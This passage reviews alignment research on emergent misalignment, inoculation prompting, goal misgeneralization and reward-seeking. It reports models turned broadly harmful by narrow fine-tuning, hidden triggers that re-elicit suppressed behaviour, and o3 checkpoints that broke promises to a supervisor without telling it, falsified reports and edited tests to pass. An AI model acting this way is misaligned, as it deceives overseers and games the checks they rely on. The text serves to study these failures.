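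This is weak evidence against explaining rules in general. Khursheed and colleagues trained one fairly small model once on each constitution, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason for being honest or avoiding harm. They cite two other studies from 2026 in which explanations helped. In one, by Li and colleagues, models given the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

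### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also select a harmful concept. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly harmful, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In the training examples, users asked for programming help and the assistant wrote code with security holes without warning them. The fine-tuned model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

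In a control dataset, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this dataset seemed well behaved in the usual tests. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what it implied about the assistant.

Each example can be treated as evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose a pretrained model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to write a security hole the user didn't ask for. Ten independent examples multiply the odds of malice by 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. If the user asked for the security hole, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate these odds. But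 a malicious character explains the examples, and it implies bad behaviour on other subjects too.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight areas, including law, science and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment, although a reward is a single number and contains no example of malicious text. Wang and colleagues infer from this that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

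They then looked for that representation in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find which features became more active after the bad training. The feature they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in open models to pretraining text. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

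A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn the narrow behaviour, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that producing the narrow version requires a training penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other areas. With this penalty, models learned to give bad medical advice but did not misbehave on general questions. Models learn the broad trait, like the background in the cow pictures, because it is easier to learn than a narrower rule that also fits the data.

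Researchers disagree about whether the examples select a malicious character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment by training a model on answers that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still treats such answers as malicious. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that the training destabilizes the model's usual character without replacing it with a coherent evil one.

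Tagade and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" a hundred times. Most no longer answered consistently or reliably named the company that made them. Their ability to recognize their own writing usually fell to about chance. In GPT-4.1, various kinds of harmless training, including general knowledge questions and practice at recognizing its own summaries, reversed most of the damage. This is easier to explain if the harmless training restores a disrupted character. But the persona features are direct evidence that specific bad characters influence the answers. Both accounts may be partly right, since a model could draw on several such characters without settling on one.

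### Inoculation prompting

If emergent misalignment depends on what the examples imply about the assistant, a developer can change that implication without changing the examples. Tan and colleagues do this with inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training data, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In terms of the earlier example, a helpful assistant given that instruction would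 speak Spanish anyway, so its answers are not evidence that it prefers Spanish in general.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An irrelevant instruction did not help, and neither did one that closely resembled an effective instruction but did not mention the coding errors.

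Tan and colleagues also tested whether the method depends on what the model already knows. They first trained a smaller model to speak Spanish whenever the prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then inoculated the model against Spanish almost as well as a prompt that named the language. A similar attempt with "Alice", whom the model had learned to associate with capital letters, was less effective, so a learned association isn't always enough.

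Inoculation can leave the unwanted trait in the model, where it can reappear in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts still brought out misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with other remedies as well as inoculation, including mixing bad examples with good ones and training on good examples afterwards. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers with and without a reminder of the training data.

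| Training | Reminder in the prompt | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | The answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

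The last row changes the interpretation of the original control experiment. GPT-4.1 had still learned the broad trait despite the legitimate purpose, but mostly showed it only on prompts that mentioned such a purpose. GPT-4o showed little of this effect. The third row also qualifies Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, because their tests did not include a reminder of this kind.

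Inoculation can strengthen a trait when the inoculating instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 harmless answers matching facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt used the same answer format as those examples. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model stopped claiming to be Hitler when that instruction was absent, but made the claim nearly every time when it was present. In some runs, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the claim.

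Whether a prompt triggers the behaviour therefore seems to depend more on how closely it resembles the instruction than on what it asks for. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the internal activity they produce is closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity in internal activity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version of the method that marks unsafe behaviour with an invented token. Prompts containing the token made misalignment more common, often even when they were negated.

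Inoculation works better when a model trains on answers it wrote itself under the inoculating instruction. The model was already more likely to produce these answers than another model's, so training on them should change it less. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way and found that repeating the exact instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Instructions similar or opposite to the original no longer had any visible effect. Training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B. These results matter because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own answers.

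Another option is to combine inoculation with training that reinforces the model's usual character. Tagade and colleagues mixed a model's own descriptions of itself into the data on unpopular tastes and added the inoculating instruction. The combination reduced misalignment more than either method alone, including under prompts similar in meaning to the instruction, and the model still learned the unpopular tastes.

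## When a proxy becomes the goal a system pursues

Most of the models discussed so far answered one question at a time, so relying on a proxy led to wrong answers only where the proxy failed. An agent takes many actions in a row and can use all of its skills to pursue a proxy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study agents that keep their abilities in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the one their reward specified. They argue that this can be worse than a loss of ability, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an agent that has lost its abilities mostly causes accidents.

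### Lost abilities, wrong goals and wrong rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent gained reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. It started with no information about the order, but it learned to follow a bot in the same world that visited the spheres correctly.

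The researchers then tested the agent in two altered worlds. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot, losing more and more reward, when doing nothing would usually have earned about zero. The agent's past reward was among its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

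The reward in this example was correct throughout. A badly written reward causes a different failure, in which the agent scores well while doing something its developers didn't want. For example, the robot that moved a spoon behind a patient's head earned high reward from a flawed reward model. By contrast, an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly even on the reward used to train it.

| Failure | Skills in the new situation | Score on the training reward |
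|---|---|---|
| Loss of ability | Lost | Low |
| Misgeneralized goal | Kept | Low |
| Badly written reward | Kept | High |

To make "pursuing a goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path is for agents pursuing various possible goals and for policies pursuing none. If the path is more probable for the goal-directed agents and the reward is low, the goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid, an agent that went to its target's former location had a probability of over 99.9 percent of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 percent for an agent that got stuck after starting from a new square.

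*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. Both definitions concern behaviour, so neither implies that the system internally represents its goal or wants anything.

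The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues. In each one, the computer asks for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives reward, but running right is a perfect proxy for getting it.

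Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had varied in layout and difficulty, which made the agents' skills robust. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so this variety could not teach the agents whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

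When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and randomizing the coin in more levels helped further. The 2 percent figure doesn't carry over to other games. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though it stopped being a perfect proxy as soon as the cheese could be anywhere else.

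A success rate can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent trained in the same way on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected 59.13 percent of them. A program that chose randomly among three rightward moves collected 55.50 percent, because many coins lie in its path. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

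Langosco and colleagues also found that one agent could contain two proxies. Their agents consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the final wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic's values, it would have stayed at the wall, but it ran straight through in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, although both were trained with the same rewards for coins.

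### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same best policies in every training situation. An agent is robustly capable if it finds a best policy in every situation it might face. Suppose the training environment is ambiguous between a proxy and the intended goal, but the two diverge badly in some other situation. A training method that could return any agent that is robustly capable in training could then return one that pursues the proxy in new situations.

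An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in every situation also does what is best for the intended goal during training, so the rewards do not correct it. It fails only in situations where the proxy and the intended goal diverge, and training included none of these.

Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty. They want to train an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. A model that learns to judge code from an engineer's verdicts could learn to report whether the code is correct, or what the engineer would say. If the engineer is always right during training, both policies earn full reward. They give different answers later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. So even if the feedback in training is perfect, the model may later reproduce mistakes the evaluator would make on other cases.

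The second theorem covers mistakes during training, and its conclusion is stronger. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. In that case, every robustly capable agent predicts the evaluator. Suppose code written in a certain style has a bug 70 percent of the time, but the engineer finds it elegant and approves it 80 percent of the time. Answering "correct" then earns the reward 80 percent of the time, so it is the best policy for earning reward even though the code is probably faulty.

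Random slips are much less harmful, as they were with labels. If the engineer slips equally often on correct and faulty code, the honest answer still earns the most reward on average. But if slips are more common in one direction, the cut-off between the two answers moves, and code that is slightly more likely to be faulty than correct can still get approval more often than not. By the theorem's definition, this is a learnable mistake, even though the slips follow no pattern in the code.

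Both theorems depend on strong conditions. The result about perfect feedback shows that training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator, but not how likely this is. The result about learnable mistakes covers only agents that choose the best policy for earning reward, which real models don't always do. It also assumes that the agent's answers don't affect the facts in question, and that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. The impossibility applies to training with feedback based only on an agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on a model's internal workings might avoid it.

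### Whether real training is indifferent

The perfect-feedback theorem also requires that training favour neither the honest agent nor the one that predicts the evaluator. Taken literally, this is unrealistic. Networks tend to learn the easier of two equally predictive features, so training favours some goals over others even when they earn the same reward.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured such preferences in small mazes. Agents earned reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies on a second object, which made 108 agents in all. They then presented each agent with 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

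The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training had rewarded them for choosing sensibly. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape.

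Training order also mattered. Agents still favoured features of their first object after training on a second, even if the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then red rings would favour rings less than one trained on black crosses and then red rings. Similarly, a network that has learned the background has little error left from which to learn the animal. Brown and Young could predict much of the agents' behaviour from training history alone, using a model with only a few parameters.

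Training in these mazes thus clearly favoured some goals over others, but for reasons unrelated to what anyone intended. Which goals it favours also varies between set-ups. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Large language models may differ again, because they often have a concept of the intended goal before reinforcement learning begins. That could make them more likely to learn the intended goal, but they can also have a concept of what an evaluator will approve, and could learn to pursue that instead.

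Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either. The theorem therefore still applies when a method favours one agent but the developers don't know it. To escape the theorem, developers would need to know that their training favours the intended goal.

### Models that follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models follow their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that seek reward as an end in itself and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as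 avoiding further changes to their goals.

A model that does what its grader rewards and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents for one copy said the grader had a certain preference, and those for the other said it had the opposite one. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks. The more the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model was.

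The grader's preference could have been stated in the prompt instead of in documents, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents also had to describe what somebody else wanted, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So in one set of documents the grader preferred one style and users preferred the alternative, and another set swapped the preferences. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, because the model trained on them could have imitated that behavior.

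To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the measurement still leaned slightly towards the grader for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to the original model's existing tilt towards the grader, which that version's training had to overcome.

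They then measured four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and included no safety training. The documents concerned three harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the checkpoints followed the grader more as training went on, no matter which other party the documents put in conflict with it. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

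A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its work only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

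| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it without telling the supervisor. The difference was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

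The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing changed little. When the documents instead said that the grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise only 9 percent of the time, even though the same documents said its developers wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below their original rate, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent.

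Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. After this training, the average effect of the grader's supposed taste in coding style on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

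### Why more varied training may not help

In CoinRun, moving the coin during training lowers the reward of an agent that only runs right, so training can correct it. Developers can't use more varied examples to correct a model that tries to satisfy its grader, because every new example is also graded and the model gets a high reward if it correctly predicts what the grader will approve. Where the grader is wrong, as verifiers often are, this model gets more reward than one that pursues the intended goal.

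Punishing bad behaviour when it appears may not remove the tendency either, because the model might learn only that graders check for that behaviour in that kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues cite some early support for this from their previous work, in which training against deceptive behaviour generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

These results don't measure how often released models break promises. The checkpoints came from a single run of one model family, and models normally get safety training before release. That training might remove the tendency, or it might teach the model what safety graders reward, and the experiment can't show which. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so a null result in another model could mean either that the model doesn't follow its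 grader or that the documents didn't work.

Other companies' models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues report that an Anthropic monitor that reads internal activity found such signs in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading in those episodes. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than behaviour that changes with the grader's preferences, but it makes ordinary tests less informative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

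### Minimizing the worst-case regret

For proxies like the right-hand end of a level, developers can search for the situations that expose them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, train a mouse to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. An agent that always goes to the corner does well on average, so ordinary training may leave it as it is. They propose minimizing the agent's worst-case regret instead, where

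regret = best achievable reward in a situation − the agent's reward there.

The corner-seeking agent has no regret in mazes where the cheese is in the corner, but large regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary, a program that selects training mazes with high regret, will therefore keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about agents that learn to pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let α be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the goal differ, and let ε be how far below the best possible score training may stop. Pursuing the proxy lowers the average training score by at most α, so if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can end with an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose α and ε are both 1 percent, and pursuing the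 proxy can lower the score by more than 0.8 wherever it differs from the goal. If such situations make up 90 percent of real use, the agent's average score can be more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 below the best possible.

The other theorem guarantees that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's regret in real use is at most ε, however common the difficult situations are. The agent can see which situation it is in, so an ideal agent would have zero regret in every situation. An agent within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε in its worst situation, and therefore in any mixture of situations. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the proxy is.

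This resembles group DRO, which trains an image classifier to do well on its worst-performing group, but group DRO needs people to label the groups first. It also matters that the adversary looks for high regret rather than low reward, because some mazes may have no route to the cheese. Every agent scores zero in those mazes, so an adversary looking for low reward would keep choosing them, although they teach the agent nothing. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary looking for high regret leaves them out.

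The researchers compared ordinary training with two kinds of regret-based adversary. PLR⊥ stores mazes where the agent had high regret and trains on them again, while ACCEL also makes small changes to them. In the corner game, ordinary training succeeded only once the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 percent of mazes. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training succeeded once the two were apart in 1 percent of mazes.

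The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable reward in most situations. The usual estimate is the highest score the agent has reached in that maze. To test what better estimates could achieve, the researchers also computed the true best score. ACCEL with true scores remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

In the third game, ACCEL with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training because the estimates were poor. The mouse collects keys and earns reward for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys in most training mazes, so collecting every key was a good proxy. In the rare mazes with many keys and few chests, an agent seldom reached a high score by luck, so the estimate of the best achievable reward was too low and the regret looked small.

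Two assumptions limit the method more fundamentally. The first is that training can reach situations where the goal and the proxy differ. When the training data contained no mazes of this kind, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could create them. The second is that the reward is correct in those situations, so the method doesn't work when the proxy is satisfying the grader. Regret is calculated from the grader's scores, so a model that always satisfies the grader has no regret for an adversary to find.

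### Asking a person

A person can sometimes supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between the goals by looking at one typical image for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70 percent of the coins, compared with 59.13 percent for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, collected 65.42 percent.

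ACE, a company's proprietary algorithm, is similar to DivDis, which trains several classifiers to disagree and lets a person select one. Like DivDis, it needs examples in which the proxy and the goal differ, which here means levels where the coin is away from the end. The evidence for ACE comes from this one game.

The agent could also ask for help while acting. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand over individual moves to an expert, which was another agent trained with randomly placed coins. The agent asked for help whenever its uncertainty about the next action passed a threshold. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, and with each one the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely.

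But the requests came at the wrong time. The agent seldom asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, and it asked most often after it had run past the coin and reached the far wall, where the coin had always been in training. In a riskier task, asking after the mistake could be too late to help.

Trinh and colleagues next tried detecting unusual inputs, using either the game's images or the agent's internal representation of them. The internal representation worked better, but only about as well as asking the expert for help at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty about actions, probably because it spread the requests over the whole level and gave the expert a chance to help before the agent passed the coin.

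To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. Both far outperformed every other method. The program that saw the game's images asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time with a coin in view and 13.4 percent without, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

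This suggests that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin. The evidence is indirect, because a program might ignore information that is present, but it fits the finding in Langosco's experiments that the coin didn't affect the critic's values. By contrast, image networks that classified birds by the background had often learned the birds' features too, so a small balanced dataset was enough to correct them. A CoinRun agent that has learned nothing about coins would need new training before any rule based on its internal state could detect that the coin had moved.
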